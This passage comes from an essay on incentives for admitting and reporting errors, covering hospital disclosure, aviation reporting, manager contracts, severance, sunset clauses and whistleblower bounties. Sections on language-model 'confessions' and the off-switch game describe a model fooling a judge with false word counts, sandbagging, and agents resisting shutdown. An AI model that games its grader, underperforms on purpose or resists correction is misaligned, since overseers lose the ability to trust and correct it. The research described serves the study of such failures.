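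Later studies in Massachusetts found more modest benefits. Michelle Mello and colleagues (2017) followed a similar programme at four hospitals. About 91% of the incidents didn't qualify for compensation, the median payment was $75,000, and only 5% led to claims or lawsuits. When Kachalia and colleagues (2018) compared the four hospitals with others, the trends in new claims and legal costs improved at some of them, but most other measures didn't change significantly, and none of the hospitals did worse. Hospitals can therefore probably admit errors without increasing their liability costs, but they may not save as much as Michigan did.

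These programmes help hospitals more than doctors. The hospital usually pays the settlement, but when an insurer settles a written malpractice claim on behalf of a named doctor, federal law requires a report to a national database that future employers check. Doctors may therefore resist a settlement even when they pay none of it.

### Keeping the promise

The main thing that stops a principal from going back on a promise of immunity is the loss of future reports. Suppose that punishing one reporter is worth 10 to an agency but ends all later reporting, which is worth 4 a year. If the agency values each year at 90% of the one before, the future reports are worth

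4 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 36

and it keeps its promise. An official who will leave in two years counts only 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.81 = 6.8, and breaks it.

In March 1979, three years after the ASRS began, the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end the waiver. He intended to keep the reports confidential, but aviation groups objected so strongly that a congressional subcommittee held hearings, and he had to compromise. The threat to withhold future reports worked here because pilots and controllers could make it through their organisations, whereas a single pilot who stopped reporting would have had no influence.

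The compromise put the ban on using reports into federal regulations, which an administrator can't change just by announcing a new policy. The waiver has a weaker legal basis because it appears in an FAA circular that is explicitly not legally binding, so pilots still have to trust the agency to honour it. They need much less trust in NASA's confidentiality, because NASA can't hand over names it no longer has. The FAA reports that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

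RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, had none of these protections. In December 2017 she gave a patient named Charlene Murphey a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and Murphey died. Vaught promptly admitted her mistake. The hospital fired her, settled with the family, and failed to report the error to state regulators. An anonymous tip brought in federal inspectors in 2018, and prosecutors charged Vaught the next year. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge later sentenced her to three years' probation.

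Vaught had overridden a safeguard on the medicine cabinet and missed several warnings, including one on the vial. Prosecutors called this reckless. Her defenders said that nurses at the hospital often had to override the cabinet to do their jobs. People who agree that only reckless conduct deserves punishment can still disagree about this case, and a nurse deciding whether to report an error can't know which view a jury will take.

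The prosecution also showed that a hospital's promise not to punish staff who report errors doesn't bind prosecutors. A hospital that punishes nurses for admitting errors loses their future reports, but a district attorney doesn't depend on those reports and has little to lose by prosecuting. Vaught's employer, which had kept the error from regulators, faced no criminal charges. The American Nurses Association warned that the verdict would discourage reporting. It very likely had some effect, but hospitals' report counts would be as hard to interpret as NASA's.

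A system like NASA's would not have protected Vaught either, because it forwards reports of accidents with the names attached. Only a law can bind prosecutors, and Kentucky passed one in 2024 that protects health workers from criminal liability for errors, except in cases such as gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Prosecutors there can still argue that a particular error was grossly negligent.

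### The case for accountability

Bond had serious reasons for wanting to end the waiver. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he said. The FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and it blamed the waiver for stopping another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation.

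John Burton, the congressman who chaired the subcommittee, examined the cases that the FAA said it had lost. In about 28%, the FAA had failed to ask NASA about a report within the 45 days that the rules then allowed. In another 40%, he blamed the FAA's own equipment or procedures. The pilots at the airline with the blank forms were protecting themselves, but they were also sending NASA the information it wanted.

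The compromise gave Bond some of what he asked for. Before 1979, one person's report protected everyone involved in an incident. Since then, a report has protected only the person who files it, and that person must prove they filed it. The FAA can also finish its investigation and record a violation, which counts against the person next time. Reporting has grown enormously since the change, although supporters of the old rules feared it would suffer, so immunity for everyone in the cockpit seems to have been unnecessary.

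Accountability matters more in medicine than in aviation. Pilots have a powerful reason to be careful even without the threat of a fine, because they are on the plane, whereas doctors and nurses don't share their patients' risks. Most aviation reports also concern incidents that hurt nobody. A serious medical error often leaves a victim who may need both an explanation and money, and a confidential report provides neither.

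Michigan's programme partly answers this objection, because it spares individuals much of the blame while giving patients an explanation and compensation. It doesn't satisfy people who think a careless doctor deserves punishment even if that discourages reporting. Immunity is easiest to defend for near misses, where no victim has a claim and the report may be the only source of information. After a serious injury, hospitals should at least tell the patient what happened.

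### Confessions from language models

OpenAI applied a similar separation to AI training in late 2025, when its researchers trained language models to follow an answer with a "confession", a structured account of whether the answer met each of its objectives. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a second model judges the confession only for honesty, and that its score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. Even if the judge makes mistakes, honesty earns more on average as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more often than false ones. In one experiment, the researchers used a weak judge for both answers and confessions in writing tasks that required sentences of exact lengths. The model learned to fool the judge by labelling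 sentences in its answers with false word counts, but the accuracy of its confessions rose to nearly 100%. In other tests, training generally made models more likely to admit bad behaviour, although results appeared to get worse in a test of deliberate underperformance. Confessions were less reliable when a model had failed because of confusion, and they can miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. They also don't prevent bad behaviour, and if developers used them to penalise the original answers, models would again have an incentive to hide errors.

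## Contracts that reward early bad news and stopping

Abandoning a failing project can hurt a manager's reputation, so an employer may have to pay managers to admit that a project is failing. But this payment also makes failure more comfortable, so managers may work less hard to avoid it. In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) worked out how serious this problem is and how large the payment should be.

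In their model, a firm hires a manager to run a project. The manager decides whether to work hard, which the firm can't observe, and then privately sees an early sign of how the project will turn out. The manager reports to the firm, which may cancel the project. If it doesn't, everyone eventually sees whether the project succeeded. Limited liability prevents the firm from paying less than a minimum wage, which we can set at zero, so it can't fine the manager for failing.

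Suppose first that the firm can't cancel. Hard work costs the manager 10 and raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7. The smallest bonus for success that makes hard work worthwhile is

bonus = cost of extra effort / rise in the chance of success = 10 / (0.7 − 0.5) = 50

A manager who works hard then earns 35 on average, and one who coasts earns 25. The difference just covers the effort.

Here the firm can get early warnings without paying extra for them, because the bonus depends only on the outcome and the manager gains nothing by lying about the early sign. The firm can act on the warning in any way that doesn't affect the outcome, such as buying a licence for a rival technology that will be valuable if its own project fails. However, the manager also gains nothing by telling the truth, so even a small loss of reputation would be enough to keep them quiet.

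### What cancelling costs

When a firm cancels a project, it never learns whether the project would have succeeded, so it loses its only evidence of how hard the manager worked.

Suppose success earns the firm 300, failure loses it 320, and the early sign shows the manager which of three kinds of project they have:

| Early sign | Chance of success | Firm's average return from continuing | How often, with hard work | How often, without |
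|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless | 0.1 | −258 | 10% | 30% |
| Doubtful | 0.5 | −10 | 30% | 40% |
| Promising | 0.9 | 238 | 60% | 30% |

If the firm could see everything, it would cancel both the hopeless and the doubtful projects. But a manager with a doubtful project has a 50% chance of earning the bonus by saying nothing, so the firm has to pay them at least half the bonus to give a warning. A manager who has made little effort has a 70% chance of collecting that payment, compared with 40% for one who has worked hard. To make hard work worthwhile again, the firm has to raise the bonus to 83 and the payment for a warning to 42.

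| Firm's policy | Pay for success | Pay after a warning | Average pay | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancel | 50 | None | 35 | 79 |
| Cancel only hopeless projects | 50 | 5 | 35 | 105 |
| Cancel hopeless and doubtful projects | 83 | 42 | 62 | 81 |

The firm does best by cancelling only the hopeless projects. Each doubtful project it continues loses 10 on average, but the result helps the firm tell hard workers from idle ones, which saves more in pay than the projects lose.

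Levitt and Snyder prove that the main features of this example hold generally. When the firm wants hard work, the best contract cancels some projects but lets others run to the end even though the firm expects them to lose money. The manager earns less for a warning than for success, but more than for a failure he didn't announce. In the example, these payments are 5, 50 and zero. They also point out that a firm could, in theory, cancel nearly all the losing projects by continuing a tiny random share of them and paying an enormous bonus if one succeeded. Few managers would accept pay that depended so heavily on chance.

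The payment of 5 ignores reputation. If admitting failure also costs the manager 50 in future earnings, as in the earlier example of a reversal, the firm has to pay 55 for a warning, which is more than it pays for success. Shareholders might find this hard to accept. The larger payment is also easy to exploit, because a manager about to retire has no reputation to protect and would earn 55 by cancelling a promising project, compared with an average of 45 by continuing it.

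### When the firm can't promise to leave a project alone

The best contract requires the firm to continue projects it knows will probably lose money. Once the manager has reported a doubtful project, continuing it costs the firm 10 plus an average bonus of 25, while cancelling costs only the payment of 5, so the firm would like to break its promise and cancel. Managers who foresee this will describe doubtful projects as promising.

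Levitt and Snyder find that a firm that keeps the power to cancel can get fully honest reports only by cancelling every project it expects to lose money. Profit then falls from 105 to 81 (the bottom row of the table), which is barely better than never cancelling. In some of their examples, the firm does best by giving up on early warnings.

One remedy is to let the manager decide whether to stop a project. If the contract pays 50 for success, 5 for stopping and nothing for failure, a manager stops a hopeless project and continues a doubtful one, which is what the firm wants. Levitt and Snyder suggest that firms also limit their own ability to intervene by moving a team off site with its own budget, or by giving a boss too many projects to interfere in any of them. They had only anecdotal evidence for this part of the theory.

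### Paying for late success

Sticking with a familiar method when a better one exists is also an error, but nobody can report it until somebody has tried the alternative. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) argues that firms should encourage people to try it by paying them in a way that tolerates early failure and rewards later success.

A simplified version of his model has two periods. The familiar method succeeds half the time. A new method has a 40% chance of succeeding in the first period, and if it does, a 90% chance of succeeding in the second. If it fails, the agent uses the familiar method in the second period. Trying the new method first produces 1.06 successes on average, compared with 1 for using the familiar method twice. Each period of work costs the agent 5 with the familiar method and 8 with the new one. Doing nothing is free and still succeeds 20% of the time.

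| Agent's plan | Average gain with 60 for every success | Average gain with 60 for success in the second period only |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar method twice | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| New method first | 49.4 | 25.4 |
| Nothing first, then the familiar method | 37.0 | 25.0 |

If the firm pays for every success, the agent sticks with the familiar method, because it is easier and more likely to succeed at first. If the firm pays only for late success, the agent tries the new method, because what they learn is useful in the second period. Paying only for late success also costs the firm less, about 40 on average instead of 60.

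Whether a firm should go further and pay a bonus for early failure depends on how strongly that failure suggests the agent tried something new. In the example, an early failure is 1.2 times as likely with the new method as with the familiar one, while two successes in a row are 1.44 times as likely. Two successes are the better evidence, so the firm should reward those. When the new method is a long shot, an early failure can be the better evidence. Manso shows that the firm should then pay for early failure, and also reward later success enough that nobody fails on purpose. Under such a contract, somebody who fails twice can earn more than somebody who succeeds and then fails.

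As with early warnings, an agent who fails in the first period has to trust the firm to keep its promise to pay for success in the second. Manso shows that a series of short contracts can't fully replace a long one. The threat of dismissal after an early failure discourages people from doing nothing, but it also pushes them towards the familiar method.

### A test with lemonade stands

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested these ideas in a laboratory. Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, price, recipe and colour. A letter from the previous manager recommended a strategy that worked fairly well in the business district. The best strategy was to move to the school and change almost everything else, which usually meant losing money at first.

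The researchers randomly assigned participants to different pay schemes. One group got a fixed wage, another got half of all profits, and a third got half of the profits from the last 10 periods only. Two more groups had the third scheme, but their experiment ended halfway if their profits by then were below 800 francs (the experimental currency). One of these two groups got 250 francs as a kind of severance pay if that happened.

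| Pay scheme | Participants | Share at the school in the final period |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 40% |
| Half of late profits | 47 | 80% |
| Half of late profits, with a threat of termination | 71 | 45% |
| The same, with severance pay | 78 | 65% |

Participants paid for late profits also earned the most for the business, averaging 111 francs a period, compared with 102 under the fixed wage and 96 under ordinary profit sharing. They kept up their effort in the first half, even though their results then earned them nothing. They spent as long on their decisions as the profit-sharing group and about 30% longer than the fixed-wage group. The fixed-wage group explored quite a lot but took fewer notes on what they tried.

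The evidence for severance pay is weaker than the table suggests. The last two rows leave out everyone whose experiment ended early, 18% of the group without severance pay and 27% of the group with it. When Ederer and Manso included everyone by comparing locations at the halfway point, the advantage of severance pay was no longer statistically significant. Severance pay did seem to make people more willing to experiment, since they tried other locations 59% of the time in the first half, compared with 47% without it.

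The experimenters also designed the task so that a better location existed. In a real firm, the previous manager's strategy may already be the best available, and a contract that tolerates failure would then pay people to look for a better one that doesn't exist. The experiment is good evidence that the timing of rewards changes how much people explore, but it doesn't show whether exploring is worthwhile for a particular employer.

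### Funding scientists who may fail

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for the same effect in the careers of American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, appoints scientists for five years and usually renews them at least once. It funds people rather than particular projects, so scientists can drop an idea that isn't working, and the first review is lenient. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, typically gives three- to five-year grants for projects with specified results, and is less forgiving at renewal.

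The geneticist Mario Capecchi applied for a grant under the stricter system in 1980. NIH reviewers liked two of his three proposed projects but told him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, knowing that failure would probably end his funding. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice," and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Other scientists in his position may have dropped equally good projects that we never heard about.

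The researchers compared Hughes investigators with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the Hughes investigators in the characteristics that the institute considers, then measured how each group's work changed. Hughes funding seemed to increase the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. Hughes investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their own earlier work. We would expect both more successes and more failures if they were taking bigger risks.

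But the Hughes institute chooses its scientists carefully, and its panels may notice promise that doesn't appear in a list of papers and prizes. Its investigators may also benefit from more money, better colleagues and a famous name. The extra failures are useful evidence because better scientists or bigger budgets wouldn't obviously produce them. However, scientists who publish more will have more papers of every kind, including unsuccessful ones. The study also doesn't measure how quickly scientists abandoned ideas that weren't working.

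### Severance pay

When the Hughes institute ends a scientist's appointment, it continues funding for two more years so that the laboratory needn't close at once. This is a form of severance pay. Severance pay can also reward a manager for leaving quietly instead of hiding a failure in order to keep the job.

Suppose an executive knows their strategy is failing. They can hide this for another year and earn 12, or admit it and leave. Severance pay of 12 makes leaving as attractive as staying. But if running a sound business would have earned them 40, severance pay must stay well below 40, or they would prefer to fail. The experiment stayed within this limit. Participants who did well could earn about 700 francs in the second half, and even those who only just passed the threshold of 800 could expect about 400, so nobody had reason to fail deliberately for 250 francs.

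Some companies pay departing executives large sums whether or not they warned anybody of a problem. Michael Ovitz left the presidency of Disney at the end of 1996, after 14 months of a five-year contract, with severance worth about $130 million. The contract paid him for years he wouldn't work and let him keep stock options he hadn't yet earned. Shareholders sued the directors who had approved it, and lost. Payments this large give executives little reason to care whether they succeed, and executives receive them if they leave for any reason short of serious misconduct.

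Attempts to limit severance pay can fail. In 1984 the US Congress imposed an extra 20% tax on executives whose payments after a takeover reached three times their average annual pay. Many companies then made just under three times their standard, and others promised to pay the tax for their executives. Manso warns that restricting severance pay could discourage innovation. His warning is a good argument for severance pay combined with long-term rewards, but not for large payments to executives who already earn a lot whether they succeed or fail.

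Employers can also use severance agreements to buy silence. In 2016 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined BlueLinx, a building products company, $265,000 over agreements that made departing employees give up any whistleblower award. An employer that wants to hear about errors should make severance pay depend on a full account of what went wrong, and should leave employees free to give regulators the same account.

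### Sunset clauses and stopping rules

A government can arrange in advance for a failing policy to end, instead of paying somebody to end it. A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. A stopping rule ends a policy or project if some measure crosses a limit. Supporters hope people will draw fewer conclusions about the person who started a policy when it ends this way.

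A sunset clause does this only partly. If a politician could easily have renewed a policy and didn't, voters can draw much the same conclusion as from a repeal. In the earlier example, observers put the chance that an agent was able at only 25% after a reversal, and the agent lost 50. If a quarter of successful policies also lapse because the legislature runs out of time, observers put that chance at 36% after a lapse and the agent loses only 36, but the public loses a quarter of its successful policies.

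When a stopping rule is based on a public measure such as unemployment, everyone can see if the programme misses its target, so its author can no longer protect their reputation by keeping it going. The rule has to be set before the results come in, because afterwards the author can argue for an easier target.

American experience with sunset clauses is mixed. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states had one within a few years. By 1990, about a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs, partly because reviews took up a lot of legislators' time and closed few important agencies. Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It let a ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expire in 2004, although the evidence on whether the ban worked was inconclusive. Expiry dates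 force legislators to decide, but their reasons can have little to do with whether a policy has failed. A high renewal rate doesn't prove that the clauses are useless, since most of the renewed policies might have deserved renewal.

Stopping rules have a better record in medicine. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, stopped giving women a combination of oestrogen and progestin about three years early, after breast cancer cases crossed a limit the researchers had set in advance. An independent board monitored the results, so the trial's designers didn't have to judge their own work. In a 1992 laboratory experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that setting minimum targets beforehand made people less likely to keep investing in a losing choice. Governments will often find such rules harder to use, because few policies have an outcome as clear as a cancer diagnosis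 and few politicians would hand the decision to an independent board.

### An agent that wants to be stopped

All these designs assume that the agent would rather continue than stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an artificial agent would let its overseer switch it off if it had exactly the same goals as the overseer but was uncertain what they were.

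The agent has a plan and can carry it out without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the overseer either allows the plan or switches the agent off. Switching off is worth zero to the overseer.

Suppose an agent thinks its plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so if the agent decides alone, it does best to switch itself off and get zero. If it waits for an overseer who knows the plan's true value, the overseer will allow the plan only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The agent has no reason to disable its off switch, because the overseer uses it only when that helps. In general, the agent's gain from waiting for such an overseer is the smaller of two amounts, the probability of a good plan times its average benefit (6 here) and the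 probability of a bad plan times its average harm (8 here).

The result depends on the overseer knowing better than the agent. Suppose the overseer sometimes makes the wrong decision, whether the plan is good or bad.

| Agent's probability that the plan is good | Best the agent can do alone | Value of waiting for a perfect overseer | Highest error rate at which waiting still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
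| 0.60 | 0 | 6.0 | 43% |
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0% |

A confident agent accepts correction only from an overseer who is almost never wrong, and if the agent is certain, the overseer must never be wrong. Resisting correction is sometimes reasonable. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But an agent that is certain can still be wrong, and then it will resist the correction it needs.

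They also consider an overseer who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. If the agent's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

σ² × m − |μ| × q

where m is how sharply the overseer's chance of approving rises, on average, as the plan gets better, and q is the chance that the overseer overrules the agent's best guess. For a given overseer, the first term is larger when the agent is less sure, and the second is larger when the agent strongly favours one choice.

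Making an agent as uncertain as possible would make it safe to switch off, but it might not be useful enough to run, because an agent that is less sure than its evidence warrants proposes worse plans. In the simulations, agents were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Making them more willing to wait reduced their usefulness more when they had more plans to choose from.

Later work relaxed the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and any kind of irrational overseer, and finds that the agent's choice depends on five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to agents and overseers who see different things, so an overseer who reasons perfectly can still be wrong for lack of information. If the agent knows something that makes an alarming plan safe but can't explain it, an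 overseer who stops the plan looks to the agent much like one who makes mistakes.

Another limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that their agent can learn about the plan's value only from the overseer's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide. An agent that had learned everything it could about its overseer's wishes would have little uncertainty left and so little reason to wait, even if it had started with a mistaken idea of what those wishes could be. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that programming errors that cause such mistakes can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. The game also assumes that the agent wants what the overseer wants. Employers can't assume this about managers, so they have to pay them to stop.

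## Rewards for outsiders who find errors

Paying managers to admit failure works only if their employer can afford enough to get them to talk. Someone who has committed fraud may face prison, and no employer will offer enough to make up for that. A bounty avoids this problem by paying someone else, such as a colleague, a customer or a stranger, to report the error.

A bounty also affects the person at fault, because it raises the chance of detection. In the first worked example, an agent who stayed silent had a 30% chance of losing 100, while admitting the error cost 70. Suppose a colleague also knows about the error and, if there is a reward, will report it with probability w. The principal then finds out with probability

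1 − 0.7 × (1 − w)

When w reaches 57%, the chance of detection reaches 70%, and admitting the error is no worse than staying silent. If five colleagues know about the error and decide independently, a 16% chance that each reports it is enough. A bounty can therefore produce confessions even if the principal never pays it. It works best against errors that many people have to keep quiet about and does little about an error that only one person can notice.

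### When a claim is worth submitting

Somebody who suspects an error has to decide whether to report it. Write R for the reward, k for the cost of preparing the claim, D for a deposit that the claimant loses if the claim is invalid, and q for the chance that it is valid. The claimant's average gain is

q × R − (1 − q) × D − k

so the claim is worth submitting if

q ≥ (D + k) / (R + D)

With a reward of 1,000, a cost of 5 and no deposit, it pays to submit any claim that has more than a 0.5% chance of being right. A deposit of 50, lost if the claim is wrong, raises this threshold to 55/1,050, or about 5%.

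The principal has a threshold too, because it has to check every claim. Suppose a valid claim is worth 3,000 to the principal, the reward is 1,000 and checking a claim costs 100. The principal gains 2,000 from each valid claim after paying the reward, so on average it loses money checking claims with less than a 5% chance of being right. Without a deposit, people will submit many such claims. Raising the reward makes this worse, because at 2,000 even a claim with a one-in-400 chance of being right is worth submitting.

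### Awards for reporting securities fraud

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays people who voluntarily give it original information about violations. A 2010 law entitles them to between 10% and 30% of the money collected if the information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. The awards come from a fund financed by violators' penalties.

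According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency presumes the full 30% if the award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and the claimant has done nothing that would lower it. Otherwise, it pays a higher percentage for important information and for help with the investigation. It pays a lower percentage to people who took part in the violation, unreasonably delayed reporting it or interfered with their employer's own reporting system.

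The penalty for delay matters because an insider who is paid a share of the sanctions can earn more by letting a fraud grow. If the sanctions would be $2 million today and $4 million in a year, waiting raises a 30% share from $600,000 to $1.2 million. Cutting a late reporter's share to 10% reduces the award for waiting to $400,000, which is less than the award for reporting today. The SEC reduced eight awards for delay in 2025. The risk that somebody else will report first also discourages waiting. Even without the penalty, an insider in this example would expect to earn more by reporting at once if that risk were above 50%.

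In the 2025 fiscal year, the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, an average of about $1.25 million. It received about 27,000 tips, including about 12,000 from two people who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in 2025. But this rule doesn't cover tips, so someone can send thousands without penalty and claim an award only if one happens to match a case.

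Even without those two people, the SEC received roughly 300 tips for every person it paid. The comparison is rough, because awards usually go to tips from years earlier. Still, a payout of $60 million spread over 15,000 tips averages $4,000 each, a good return for someone who spends an afternoon writing a tip and has nothing to lose.

Awards have become harder to count on. The 2025 total was down from $255 million the year before, according to *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026) by Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC turned down all 24 claims in the first three months of fiscal 2026. That year's total later moved slightly ahead of 2025, but the average award fell to a record low (Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low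 in Average Size*). A single huge award can dominate a year, so the totals are weak evidence of policy. The denials could matter more to an employee deciding whether to risk a career, because the SEC judges who qualifies after it already has the information.

### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act gives whistleblowers more control. Someone who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government can sue the company on the government's behalf, which is called a qui tam suit. The government investigates and may take over the case. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. A losing defendant owes three times the damage plus penalties, and the whistleblower typically gets 15% to 30% of the recovery.

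Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 980 the year before (Justice Department, *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*). That is nearly double the annual average for 2010 to 2023 (Morgan Lewis, *DOJ Announces Highest Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries*, 2026). Qui tam suits, including those filed in earlier years, accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. Whistleblowers' shares came to just over $330 million (Mondaq, *Department of Justice Announces Record Breaking Year for False Claim Act Cases*). That is only about 6% of the $5.3 billion, probably because the total includes judgments that defendants haven't yet paid.

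About $2.29 billion came from suits that the government had declined to join, according to TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*. TAF Coalition campaigns for whistleblowers, but the figure comes from official statistics. It shows that qui tam whistleblowers don't have to depend on officials who are busy, cautious or friendly with the defendant, whereas an SEC informant can only wait for the agency to act. The disadvantage of letting people sue is that companies have to defend themselves against some suits that the government rightly thought were weak.

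Lawyers usually work for a share of the award, so they screen out many weak suits before filing. If a case takes $200,000 of work and a win would earn the lawyer $800,000, it is worth taking only if the chance of winning is at least 25%. This probably helps explain why people file far fewer qui tam suits than SEC tips.

Companies have argued in court that letting whistleblowers sue for the government is unconstitutional. In 2024, a federal judge in Florida ruled in the Zafirov case that these whistleblowers act as federal officers, and the Constitution requires the government to appoint such officers. A unanimous appeals court rejected this on September 1, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026), but sent the case back for the judge to consider whether such suits take away the president's powers. Dinsmore's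 *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that similar challenges are pending in two other appeals courts.

Uncertainty and delay both make the reward less valuable. The Zafirov case began in 2019, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). If each year of delay cuts a reward's value to someone by 10%, an award of $1 million that arrives after seven years is worth about $478,000 to them today.

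### Better tips or just more of them

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the government is a major customer and qui tam awards are often available, but only 14% in other industries. The researchers found no sign that the awards led to more frivolous suits. But health care differs from other industries in many ways, and its employees may find fraud easier to spot.

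*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) makes a better comparison, using court decisions that made qui tam suits more or less rewarding in different parts of the country. Where the rewards improved, people filed more suits, and the government investigated suits for longer and joined and settled larger shares of them. Those shares should have fallen if money had mostly attracted weak claims.

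This is good evidence that awards can bring in more useful information, at least when making a claim is expensive. It probably doesn't apply where anyone can submit a claim for free. The two people who sent the SEC 12,000 tips would have found it much harder to file 12,000 lawsuits, because they would have had to find lawyers to take them.

### Retaliation

Reporting harms employees in ways that it doesn't harm outsiders. Of the employee whistleblowers studied by Dyck and colleagues whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly.

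Suppose speaking up would cost an employee $500,000 in lost earnings and the award is $1.25 million. Submitting a tip is financially worthwhile only if the employee's chance of winning the award is above 500,000/1,250,000, or 40%. For an outsider who spends $500 on a tip, the threshold is 0.04%. The same award attracts outsiders with vague suspicions but fails to attract insiders with fairly good evidence. Protecting insiders can improve the quality of tips more than raising the award for everyone.

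The law forbids retaliation, but an employee has to prove why the boss fired them. The SEC accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer, which helps in a large company, though in a team of four the boss can guess who sent the tip.

Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel (2019) proposed a different kind of protection in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*. In their model, a wrongdoer can't see who complained but can see whether investigators arrive. If investigators come only after a complaint, their arrival proves that somebody complained. Investigators should therefore sometimes visit when nobody has complained and sometimes not visit when somebody has.

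Suppose a fraud is worth 30 to a manager, and an investigation would expose it and cost him 100. He warns his staff that if investigators arrive, he will fire whoever he suspects of talking. If investigators respond only to complaints, this threat keeps everyone quiet, so he never has to carry it out and it costs him nothing. Now suppose investigators also visit a quarter of the firms that nobody has complained about. He expects to lose 25 from these visits. He also has to fire somebody after each visit to keep the threat believable, and if a firing costs him 40 in lawsuits and lost skills, that adds 10. His expected cost is now 35, which is more than the fraud is worth to him.

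If investigators also respond to only 80% of complaints, a complaint raises the chance of a visit from 25% to 80%, instead of from zero to 100%. A visit is then much weaker evidence that an employee complained. But investigators also disturb innocent firms and don't investigate some guilty ones, which would be hard to justify to a victim whose complaint they ignored.

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Laura Boudreau and colleagues tested a similar idea by telephoning garment workers in Bangladesh and asking whether their managers had harassed them. They told some workers that the survey would randomly record a share of "no" answers as "yes", so that a recorded "yes" couldn't prove that anyone had complained. The estimated share of workers reporting physical harassment rose from 1.5% to about 6%, and reports of sexual harassment rose by a similar proportion. The survey randomised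 answers rather than investigations, but it strongly suggests that fear had kept many workers silent and that adding random noise can reduce that fear.

### Bug bounties and machine-generated reports

Bug bounties pay people who find security flaws in software. Until recently, a convincing report took skill and time to write, which kept out many weak claims. If a report took half a day's work worth $100 and the reward was $1,000, the sender needed at least a 10% chance of being right to break even. A language model can write a convincing report in minutes, and if that cuts the cost to $5, a 0.5% chance is enough.

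The curl project, which makes a free tool for transferring data, suffered from this. The tool has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to *The pressure*, by its founder, Daniel Stenberg. The project began offering bounties through the reporting platform HackerOne in April 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. After staying above 15% for years, the share of reports that proved right fell below 5% in 2025. The maintainers still had to check the rest, and curl ended the bounty on January 31, 2026.

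In theory, ending the bounty should work much like introducing a deposit, because people who report flaws also want public credit. If that credit is worth 100 to someone and a report costs 5, the threshold without a cash reward is 5%, the same as with a cash reward of 1,000 and a deposit of 50.

Reports fell at first. In late February, Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the flood had "dried out substantially", although he thought curl's simultaneous move from HackerOne to GitHub might partly explain the drop. The project returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without paying for reports. According to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports then rose to about twice the 2025 rate, but this time most were of high quality, and the share confirmed as vulnerabilities recovered to about 15% or 16%.

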